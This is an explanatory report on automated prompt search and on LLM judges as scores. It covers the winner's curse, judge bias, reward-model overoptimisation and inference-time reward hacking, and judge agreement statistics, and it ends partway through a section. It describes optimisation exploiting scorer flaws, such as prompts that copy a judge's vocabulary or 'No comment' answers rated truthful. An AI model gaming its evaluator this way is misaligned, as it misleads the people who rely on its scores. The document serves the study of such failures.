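# The reliability of LLM judges and response length as scores in automated prompt search

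## How automated prompt search works and what scores it uses

A prompt is the text that tells a large language model (LLM) what to do. Small changes in wording can affect the results a lot, often in ways the writer could not have predicted. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a model the same school mathematics problems with different instructions. It solved 71.8% of them with "Let's think step by step" and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together", but only 49.4% with an instruction that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step".

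Automated prompt search, also called prompt optimisation, uses a program to find better prompts by trial and error. The program generates candidate prompts, scores each one's outputs, and keeps or rewrites the best prompts. Qualities that the score doesn't measure have no direct influence on which prompt is selected.

### The loop on one task

Suppose an energy supplier wants short summaries of customer complaints for the staff who handle them. Someone writes a starting prompt, "Summarise this complaint", and collects 200 old complaints. An LLM then writes ten variants of the prompt. One might specify three bullet points, and another might specify that the opening sentence state the customer's demand. A search program runs every variant on a batch of complaints, a scorer gives each summary a number, and the program averages these scores for each prompt. It drops the weak prompts and passes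 the strong ones back to the LLM, often with examples of where they failed, to generate new variants. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average score.

The supplier wants summaries that state what went wrong and what the customer is asking for, with nothing invented. This is the target property, but the program maximises a number called the proxy score instead. On arithmetic problems with known answers, the proxy score closely matches the target property. For complaints, the supplier has no formula for a good summary, so it has to use a substitute that a computer can produce, such as a grade from a second LLM or a word count.

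*Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (2026) gives the usual objective in symbols. For a prompt p and a dataset D of questions q with reference answers y, the score is

S(p, D) = (1/|D|) · Σ s(M(q; p), y)

Here M(q; p) is the model's output on question q under prompt p, and s is the scoring function that compares this output with the reference answer y. The search looks for the prompt with the highest S on the validation set, the tasks used to compare candidates and pick the winner. The developer then runs the winner on a held-out set, which neither the search nor the choice of winner has used, and reports that result. The formula is hard to apply to the complaints because nobody has a reference answer for them.

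Many searches also keep a separate training set, and the LLM reads the failures on it when rewriting a prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical small setup. It split 100, 200 or 300 examples equally between training and validation, ran three rounds of rewriting with GPT-4o-mini both doing the task and proposing new prompts, and used the test set only after the search ended. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, set aside no validation set by default and ranked prompts by their accuracy on the training examples. Those accuracies were often 5% to 20% higher than the accuracies on test problems, because choosing the highest score favors prompts that scored well partly by luck.

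### Early methods: from a ranking to written criticism

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. An LLM receives a few inputs with their correct outputs and generates instructions that might have produced those outputs. The program scores these instructions on a small part of the data and evaluates only the promising ones further. Zhou and colleagues tried two scores. One was whether the output matched the reference answer, and the other was the probability the model assigned to the reference answer given the instruction. Matching tracked test accuracy better. They also had the LLM write variants of the best-scoring instructions, but this added so little that they left it off by default, so the score is normally used only to rank the instructions.

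OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, shows scores to the LLM that writes the prompts. In each round, this LLM receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, lowest first, along with three sample tasks, and writes eight new instructions. Hiding the scores made the search worse. Despite its name, the "scorer LLM" in the OPRO paper only does the task, and the program grades its answers by checking them against references.

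A numerical score can show that a prompt failed, but not why, so Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) added written criticism in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. Their method, ProTeGi, runs a prompt on 64 examples, shows an LLM four of the errors at a time, and has it describe what in the prompt could have caused them. The LLM then edits the prompt to fix the problem. Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a "gradient", by analogy with the quantity in calculus that an optimiser uses to decide which way to move. The criticism guides only the rewriting, and a numerical metric still determines which four prompts go through to the next round. In the experiments this was F1, a standard measure of classification accuracy. Pryzant and colleagues say the method would also work for summarisation with a different metric. The code would allow this, but the energy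 supplier would still have the difficult task of choosing that metric.

In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to systems with several steps. An LLM criticises the final output, another call turns this into criticism of the prompt that led to it, and a third call rewrites the prompt. The objective can be a text instruction to an evaluating LLM instead of a numerical score. In their own prompt experiments, however, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reference answers and accepted a new prompt only when it scored better on the validation set than the previous one. Researchers are still developing such methods, and the prompts printed in *STEVE* (2026) instruct the evaluating model: "Our only goal is to improve the above metric, and nothing else."

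### The methods in use in 2026

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared their method with MIPROv2, GEPA and TextGrad, which they chose as widely adopted alternatives. Newer tools have replaced APE and OPRO but still use parts of them.

MIPROv2 searches over instructions and worked examples together. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) introduced its predecessor, MIPRO. MIPROv2 first runs the task on training examples and saves the attempts that pass the metric, to use as worked examples in the prompt. An LLM then proposes a set of instructions. Finally, Bayesian optimisation looks for the best pairing of instructions and worked examples, using a statistical model to predict from the combinations already tried which untried ones are likely to score well. For the complaints, the score would therefore determine both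 the winning prompt and the sample summaries that the prompt presents as good ones.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the rewriting model more to read. The model receives the full trace of an attempt, including the reasoning, the tool calls and their results, plus any text the evaluator produced while computing the score, such as a compiler error or a list of failed criteria. It uses this to diagnose the fault and propose a new prompt. GEPA tries the new prompt on a small batch and runs it on the whole validation set only if the score on that batch improves.

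GEPA also differs from OPRO in how it chooses the next prompt to rewrite. OPRO builds on the prompts with the best average scores. GEPA records the top score on each validation task and keeps a Pareto set, which contains every prompt that leads on at least one task, except those that another prompt matches or beats on every task. For example, one complaint prompt may do best on billing disputes, while another has a lower average but does best on long angry letters. Ranking by average would discard the second prompt, but GEPA may still pick it for the next rewrite. The more tasks a prompt leads on, the more likely GEPA is to pick it. In a comparison on four tasks, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, against 6.1 for always rewriting the current best prompt. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set. GEPA uses most of its runs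 for validation, where scores serve only to select prompts.

PrefPO, the method of Singhal and colleagues, uses no labels or numerical scores during the search. The user supplies a starting prompt and a description of good output. In each round, the program draws two prompts from a pool and runs both. An LLM compares the outputs against the description, picks the better one and explains what the other lacks. It never sees the prompts themselves, so a prompt cannot win by asking for qualities that its output lacks. Another LLM call rewrites the losing prompt using this explanation, and the new prompt joins the pool. Singhal and colleagues do use numerical scores to choose the final prompt. Where a validation set exists, they take the prompt that does best on it. On an instruction-following benchmark, they ran each prompt 20 times and took the first one that passed every time or, if none did,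 the one with the highest pass rate.

*REprompt* (2026) describes two earlier methods that use pairwise comparison, one relying on human preferences alone and the other replacing the people with an LLM.

### What can serve as the score

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs under written instructions. Pointwise judging grades a single output, while pairwise judging picks the better of two. Some alternatives to LLM judges cost less and others cost more, but the scoring methods differ mainly in the information they use.

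| Scorer | What it works from | Cost | On a complaint summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a reference answer | The output and a correct answer | Almost nothing once the answers exist | Rejects good summaries that use other words |
| Programmatic check | The output and a fixed rule | Almost nothing | Can confirm that an account number appears |
| Response length or another count | The output alone | Almost nothing | Can enforce a limit of 60 words |
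| Pointwise LLM judge | The complaint, the output and written criteria | One model call per output | Can grade accuracy and completeness |
| Pairwise LLM judge | The complaint, two outputs and written criteria | One model call per pair | Can pick the better summary, but gives no grade |
| People | All of the above, and knowledge of the job | Minutes of paid time | Closest to the target property |

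Real systems often mix these scores. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A wrong answer sets the reward to zero. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of checks that each cited link exists in the collection and that the citations are numbered properly, plus grades from LLM judges for whether each source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. They used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 held-out tasks for the final test.

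The energy supplier has fewer options than Lumer and colleagues because its task is open-ended. Two good summaries of the same complaint may have almost no phrases in common, so matching against a reference is of little use even if someone writes the references. Fixed rules can check a summary's form but little of its content. People could judge the content, but a search needs more scores than they could reasonably provide. The GEPA runs of Agrawal and colleagues used an average of 3,936 scored attempts per task. At two minutes a summary, a person would need about 131 hours to score that many, and the program would have to wait for the scores before starting each new round. OPRO's defaults on the mathematics problems (200 rounds, eight prompts a round, about 260 problems per prompt) produce more than 400,000 answers to score. An LLM judge scores an answer in seconds and a word count takes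 almost no time, so searches on open-ended tasks often use one or the other.

*Textual User Taste* (2026) describes an industry recommender system that needed written profiles of its users' tastes but had no reference profiles to compare them with. The developers had LLM judges grade the profiles for factuality, coherence and specificity, and used MIPROv2 to optimize the average of the evaluation metrics. They decided whether to deploy a prompt based on a wider evaluation of how useful its profiles were downstream, not on this average alone.

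In the same work, the developers compared seven hand-written prompts and found that the longest gave the most factual and coherent profiles, while a shorter one gave the most specific. They concluded that prompt length is a poor proxy for quality. Prompt length is easily confused with response length, which is the number of words in the output. A 2,000-word prompt can demand a one-line answer, and a prompt as short as "Tell me everything" can produce pages. Papers on prompt search often report prompt length, since it adds to the cost of every call. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, and Singhal and colleagues that TextGrad's grew to as much as 14.7 times the original, but these figures don't measure response length.

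### A judge that reports and a judge that steers

A study of prompt search can use an LLM judge during the search or after it, and *PrefPO* does both. During the search, GPT-5 compared outputs, and its comparisons determined which prompts the program rewrote and how. After the search, GPT-4.1 rated the finished prompts for readability and similar qualities. A bias in GPT-4.1 would make the published ratings somewhat inaccurate, but a bias in GPT-5 would be more serious because fifteen rounds of rewriting can build it into the prompts.

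An automatic grader can be accurate enough to report results and still be a poor objective for prompt search, as Zhou and colleagues found in 2022. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, which came with two fine-tuned models that grade answers, one for truth and one for informativeness. The benchmark's creators had found that these grades agreed with human ones over 90% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues used the grades as the objective of their search method, APE, some of the prompts it found reached very high truthfulness with answers such as "No comment". The grade was correct, since "No comment" is not false, but such answers tell the reader almost nothing. Searching on both grades together produced answers that were true and informative over 40% of the time, against 30% for a prompt written by people, although the prompts APE found still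 tended to cluster at the two extremes, very truthful or very informative.

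## What happens when a search selects on an imperfect score

Suppose the energy supplier's program has 20 candidate prompts, and an LLM judge has graded the summaries that each one produced. The prompt with the highest average grade may write the best summaries. It may also write in a style that this judge overrates, or it may have had a lucky run. The score contains all of this:

S = Q + B + E

Q is the true quality of the prompt's outputs, averaged over all the complaints the supplier might send. B is judge bias, the average amount by which this judge overrates or underrates the prompt's outputs. Grading more complaints does not reduce it. E is scoring noise from the particular complaints in the validation set and from random variation between runs. It averages out with more data. The program computes S but cannot separate it into these three parts.

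### What the winner's score is made of

Quality, bias and luck can all raise a prompt's score, so picking the highest S favours overrated and lucky prompts as well as good ones. If the three are unrelated, the winner tends to be above average on each. The one that varies most between candidates contributes most to the winner's lead. If the 20 prompts are almost equally good and the validation set is small, the lead is mostly due to luck.

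To put numbers on this, assume that each part follows a normal distribution across the candidates, and measure each part from its average. Let m(n) be the average value of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. If σ_S is the standard deviation of the scores, then

winner's average score = m(n) · σ_S

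winner's average quality = m(n) · Cov(Q, S) / σ_S

The covariance Cov(Q, S) is positive if better prompts tend to score higher and negative if they tend to score lower. Replacing Q with B or E gives the winner's average bias or noise. The three covariances add up to the variance of S, so the three parts add up to the winner's score.

Now suppose the three parts are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance of S is then 3, so σ_S is 1.73, and the best of 20 candidates scores about 3.23 on average. Quality, bias and noise each contribute 1.08 of that, so a developer who reads the score as quality overestimates the winner threefold. This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. A perfect scorer would have found a prompt with a quality of 1.87 on average.

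Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same result for programs that rewrite a prompt and keep the rewrite if it scores better. Their tasks have fixed scoring rules and no judge, so their formula covers noise but not judge bias. Under this rule, the overestimate is larger when most rewrites do harm. For example, if a rewrite lowers accuracy by one point and the test's noise has a standard deviation of one point, the rewrite passes about 16% of the time. When it passes, it appears to raise accuracy by 0.53 points on average, so its measured effect is 1.53 points too high. If every rewrite lowers accuracy by the same amount and the program draws new tasks each round, accuracy falls over time while every accepted rewrite shows a gain.

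Most programs reuse the same validation tasks, so later rewrites have to beat the current prompt's lucky score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It may keep out harmful rewrites, but it may also keep a prompt in place that won partly by luck. Their experiments did not isolate its effect.

Using four times as many validation tasks halves the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, this raises the winner's quality from 1.08 to 1.24 and cuts its noise to 0.31. Hu and Tang also found that scores were less inflated with more tasks. Final validation scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. But the winner's bias in the example also rises to 1.24, because bias has more influence on which prompt wins when there is less noise. Even with unlimited tasks, bias would make up half of the winner's lead.

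### Why a held-out set does not reveal judge bias

Suppose the developer now runs the winning prompt on new complaints and has the same judge grade the summaries. The luck that helped the prompt win does not carry over, so the noise averages zero and the expected score falls from 3.23 to 2.16. The bias remains in full because the same judge is grading the same kind of summary. The developer attributes the drop to overfitting and may accept 2.16 as the corrected figure, even though the true quality is still 1.08.

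*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a predictive model is used to choose a treatment. The example meets conditions that analysts usually find reassuring: the model is accurate and calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and separate data are used for choosing and evaluating. The chosen treatment still has a real outcome of zero, although its predicted outcome is comparable to the best achievable one. The model has the wrong form, and its error is large for the treatment it ranks first. A judge can fail in the same way if it grades typical summaries accurately but overrates the unusual ones that a search selects.

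### When selection lowers quality

According to the formula, the winner is worse on average than a prompt picked at random whenever Cov(Q, S) is negative. If the noise is independent of the other parts,

Cov(Q, S) = Var(Q) + Cov(Q, B)

Var(Q) is never negative, so selection lowers quality only when Cov(Q, B) is negative enough to outweigh it. For example, the supplier's staff may need brief summaries while the judge gives its best grades to exhaustive ones. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, bias has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.7, then Cov(Q, B) is −1.4 and Cov(Q, S) is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. With the same noise as before, the top-scoring prompt out of 20 has an average quality of −0.42.

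This happens only if the bias is negatively correlated with quality and also varies more than quality does. If both have a standard deviation of 1, even a correlation of −0.99 leaves the covariance between score and quality slightly positive, so selection still raises quality a little.

Some scoring errors don't change which prompt the search selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that if a judge adds one point to every prompt's score, the ranking stays the same. The table compares the cases for 20 candidates.

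| Case | Winner's score | Quality | Bias | Noise | Same judge, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent parts, each with standard deviation 1 | 3.23 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| The same, with four times as many tasks | 2.80 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 2.49 |
| Judge adds 1 to every prompt | 3.64 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.32 |
| Bias with standard deviation 2 and correlation −0.7 with quality | 3.34 | −0.42 | 2.71 | 1.04 | 2.30 |

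On new tasks, the judge that adds a point to every prompt's score gives its winner 2.32, and the judge whose bias opposes quality gives its winner 2.30. A developer could not tell from these scores that the first prompt is well above average and the second is below average.

An error that is the same for every prompt is harmless even if it differs from task to task. A judge may grade every summary of an angry letter harshly, but if all 20 prompts summarise the same letters, they all lose the same amount. People usually check a judge by correlating its grades with reference grades over a whole dataset. This correlation goes up if the judge and the reference agree about which tasks are hard, but that agreement doesn't help in choosing between prompts.

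*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 questions with four responses each. GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole dataset, but 0.27 among responses to the same question. Choosing the response with the top grade achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. In the normal model, this share equals the correlation between quality and score, so the correlation within questions predicts 27%, which is much closer to the result than the 47% predicted by the overall correlation. GPT-5 also gave both responses the same grade in about two thirds of the comparisons, which left many choices to chance.

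### How far best-of-n selection can move the outputs

Landesberg's test uses best-of-n selection, which applies the same procedure to responses instead of prompts. The model answers an input n times under one fixed prompt, and a scorer picks the best answer. The scorer can only pick a response that appears among the n draws, so selection can make a response at most n times as likely as before, which limits how much this method can change the model's behaviour.

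Researchers usually measure such changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output of the changed system, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old probability, and average this over the new outputs. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the system moves towards outputs that used to be rare. For best-of-n selection it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

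The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by score and giving each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so the probability density of the highest of n draws, n·u^(n−1), is also the ratio of new to old probability. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and the average of log u for the highest of n draws is −1/n. The formula is exact if no responses tie and an upper bound if some do. With natural logarithms, it gives 0.64 for four draws, 2.05 for 20 and 5.91 for 1,000.

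Limiting divergence limits how much selection can help or harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that if quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of D can raise average quality by at most σ√(2D). For 20 draws, this bound is 2.02σ, just above the 1.87σ gain a perfect scorer would achieve.

Wahi gives a matching limit on the harm. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, a divergence of D can add at most M√(D/2) to the average overrating. That limit is 0.56M for four draws and 1.01M for 20. The limit for 20 draws is useless because the average error can never change by more than M. The divergence bound is therefore an informative guarantee against an unreliable judge only for a small number of draws.

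### Why short prompts can still change behaviour a lot

Developers can also limit the length of a prompt, but this does not limit how much the outputs change. "Answer in French" is three words long but changes nearly every summary. If the old prompt produced a French summary once in a million times, the divergence is at least 13.8. Best-of-n selection would need about 2.7 million draws to reach that divergence. Adding 500 words of company background, however, might barely change the summaries. A length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, but as Wahi notes, this gives no useful figure for the divergence.

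When a search picks the best of 20 prompts, the best-of-n bound limits only how far the choice departs from the prompts the LLM tends to propose. Any of those prompts may already produce very different outputs from the starting prompt, so the bound does not limit how far the outputs change from the starting prompt's. Similarly, if the supplier takes a new prompt and then picks the best of four summaries written under it, the bound limits the change from the new prompt's ordinary summaries, not from the old prompt's.

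Wahi examines whether the optimisation method that moves a system furthest from its starting behaviour necessarily carries the greatest risk. The paper compares three methods: training changes the model's weights, selection picks among its outputs, and prompt search rewrites its instructions. It presents a framework with proofs and worked calculations, but no new experiments on language models.

One of its counterexamples has three outputs that are equally likely and equally worthless. The scorer wrongly gives the second output 1 point and the others none, so the average overrating starts at 1/3. One method can move to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280 from the starting distribution. This takes probability away from the overrated output, so the method's average overrating never rises above 1/3. Another method diverges by only 0.013 but does more damage, because it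 raises the overrated output's probability, and with it the average overrating, to 0.4.

In a second calculation, Wahi compares best-of-n selection with two mathematical stand-ins, one for training and one for a prompt. The calculation uses five outputs, with an average starting quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training stand-in can shift probability freely between outputs, while the prompt stand-in can shift it only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount. In one version, the highest-scoring output is a poor one that appears once in 200 draws. Best-of-n selection raises quality to 0.68 at eight draws, but with thousands of draws it nearly always picks the poor output and quality falls to 0.10. The training stand-in peaks at 0.67 and ends at 0.40, and the prompt stand-in ends at 0.60.

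In the other version, the scorer overrates a worthless output that already makes up half of all responses. Selection and training now lower quality from the start. The prompt stand-in ends with a quality of 0.04 and a score of 0.87, so the limits that protected it when the mistake was rare did not protect it here. These stand-ins are too simple to show how often real prompts fail, but they do show that no ranking of the methods by risk holds in every case.

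Wahi derives one ranking that always holds. If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, the score's worst possible overrating of it is at least as large. A search may not find that worst case, however, and a prompt search may find an exploit that a training run misses.

A mistake also lasts longer in prompt search than in best-of-n selection. A prompt that exploits the judge, for instance by copying its vocabulary, affects every later output, whereas best-of-n selection picks an overrated answer only when one appears among the samples for that input. People can read a prompt and restore an earlier version, which is much harder to do with a change in a model's weights, but reading a prompt may not be enough to predict what it will do.

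### Measured curves for reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of selection on an imperfect score. It studies reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Gao and colleagues needed far more human quality ratings than they could afford, so they treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised responses against the proxies, either by best-of-n selection with up to 60,000 draws or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise the score of its responses.

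As the optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement and β the losses that build up later. For best-of-n selection, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed it with 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. It took far more divergence to improve or damage quality with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n selection, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence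 to compare methods.

They present the fall in the gold score as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Splitting the score into quality, bias and noise shows how this happens, since selection favours whatever raises the score, including bias and noise.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, however. In the earlier example with three independent parts, searching 1,000 candidates instead of 20 raises the winner's score from 3.23 to 5.61 and its quality from 1.08 to 1.87. Gao and colleagues prove that if quality and noise are both normally distributed, quality always rises with the proxy score. The peak must therefore come from noise with a different distribution, such as one with more extreme errors, or from another kind of error. Gao and colleagues suspect that it comes mainly from responses unlike those in the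 proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that length is always good. Optimisation then produces answers so long that this is no longer true.

The gold score also comes from a model, so the experiment does not measure how that model's judgments differ from people's. Aouad and colleagues ran a newer version in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement needed many times more data. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

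A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a model directly on preference data, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Correcting the training objective for response length did not remove the decline in quality.

None of these studies searched over prompts. An LLM judge in a prompt search also follows written instructions and may have had no training on preferences for the task. The energy supplier therefore cannot use the values of α and β to decide when to stop its search. But the studies show that a score can keep rising long after quality has started to fall.

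### When quality rises, peaks or falls

In the normal model, average quality changes linearly with the score, so stronger selection either always helps or always hurts. For stronger selection to help at first and then hurt, average quality must rise with the score over most of the scale and fall near the top. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses such cases for best-of-n selection and related methods.

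Let q(u) be the average quality of responses at score percentile u. The average quality of the response that best-of-n selection picks is then

f(n) = ∫ q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Going from one draw to two changes this average by 2·Cov(q, u), so the covariance again determines whether selection helps at first. As n grows, the selected responses come from an increasingly narrow range of top scores, and f(n) approaches the quality of the highest-scoring responses. A judge can therefore score almost every response accurately and still do harm in a large search if it is wrong about the few it scores highest.

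If quality changes direction at most once along the score scale, there are four possible outcomes:

- Quality rises with the score throughout, and more draws always help.
- Quality rises and then falls near the top, and the average peaks and then declines. If the turn comes early enough, even a second draw does harm.
- Quality falls and then rises near the top. The average can dip before it recovers, or improve from the start if the low-scoring dip is small.
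- Quality falls throughout, and any selection does harm.

Average quality can change direction more than once as the number of draws grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 80th percentiles of the judge's score and above the 99.5th, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality is then about 0.31 with one draw, 0.40 with three and 0.10 with 17, and it approaches 1 with thousands. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later recovery, although judges with this pattern of errors may be rare.

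Khalaf and colleagues also produced the peak deliberately. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation task and made the proxy score agree with the true score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As the number of draws increased, the true score rose and then collapsed. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, ordinary best-of-n selection did worse from about 50 draws onwards. A softer version, which picks at random but favours higher-scoring responses, achieved about 10% more true reward after tuning. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy models on another reward model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and again found that quality sometimes peaked and then fell.

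In other experiments, quality rose as the judge chose from more responses, with no later fall. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), LLM judges picked the best of several responses, and a separate, larger model graded the picks. The gain over a single response grew from 7.8 points with four responses to 17.2 points with 40. The grader was also an LLM, from the same model family as one of the two judges, so some of the gain may come from a bias they share. Quality could also start to fall beyond 40 responses.

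The judge's scores alone cannot show where the peak is, because they keep rising past it. HedgeTune, a tuning method, finds the peak using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. Khalaf and colleagues, who developed it, suggest that an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model could supply the true scores. But if that judge has the same bias as the one guiding the selection, HedgeTune will put the peak in the wrong place.

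## How far LLM judges agree with people and with themselves

Before the energy supplier uses a judge's grades to choose between prompts, it can have people grade some of the same summaries and count how often the judge agrees with them. Researchers test LLM judges in much the same way. Their results depend heavily on which statistic they report and on how they treat ties and disagreements between people.

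### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, also called exact match, is the share of outputs on which the judge and the person give the same verdict. Suppose each of them passes or fails 100 summaries:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person fails | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 75 passes and 5 fails, so raw agreement is 80%. But a judge that passed every summary automatically would also agree with the person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

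κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if both kept their overall pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. In the example, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so kappa is 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance agreement.

This judge would work poorly in a prompt search. It passes 94% of the good summaries (75 of 80), but also 75% of the bad ones (15 of 20). If these rates hold for every prompt, a prompt that produces only good summaries scores 94% and one that produces only bad summaries scores 75%. Raising the share of good summaries by 10 points therefore raises the score by less than 2 points. With 200 complaints, the score's sampling error is also about 2 points, which could easily hide the improvement.

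Agreement figures also depend on the mix of good and bad outputs in the test. If half the summaries were bad and the judge kept the same error rates, raw agreement would fall from 80% to 59% and kappa from 0.23 to 0.19.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that works with more than two raters and can treat a near miss on a grading scale as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, the judge and the person together gave 170 passes and 30 fails, and two of these 200 verdicts drawn at random differ 25.6% of the time, which is the expected disagreement. The judge and the person disagree on 20% of the summaries, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.256, or 0.22, almost the same as kappa.

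Test–retest reliability measures how well a judge agrees with itself when it grades the same outputs again. Researchers can calculate it with raw agreement or alpha by treating each run as a separate rater.

None of these statistics separates scoring noise from judge bias. Two judges might each disagree with the supplier's staff on 20% of summaries and have the same kappa, even if one makes random mistakes, which are only noise, and the other errs only by passing bad summaries that use bullet points. A search can raise the scores the second judge gives by finding a prompt that asks for bullet points.

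### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. Every judge used the same pairwise instructions at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output vary least. Norman and colleagues also suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the results may not apply to those models with reasoning switched on.

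The three benchmarks test somewhat different things. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chatbot responses, with experts' preferences as the reference. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of responses from areas such as mathematics and coding, with objective correctness as the reference. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one response is already labelled as better. The table gives results for six of the judges.

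| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

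On MT-Bench, exact match ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 across the 21 judges, while kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call the difference "kappa deflation", and it averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell good responses from bad ones.

The ranking of the judges also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between two of the benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on every benchmark.

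Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie within 13.5 points of each other. Neighbouring judges are less than a point apart on average, while the sampling error of a single kappa from 2,391 comparisons is about 1.4 points. Sampling error is too small to explain Llama's fall from 0.465 to 0.283, though. A model can predict people's preferences between chat responses fairly well and still be bad at recognising a wrong answer. None of the three benchmarks contains complaint summaries, so the energy supplier can use them to shortlist judges but not to predict how well any judge will do on its task.

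### How much of the gap comes from ties

Correction for chance explains only part of the large gap between exact match and kappa on MT-Bench. Exact match there leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but their figures cannot all describe the same comparisons.

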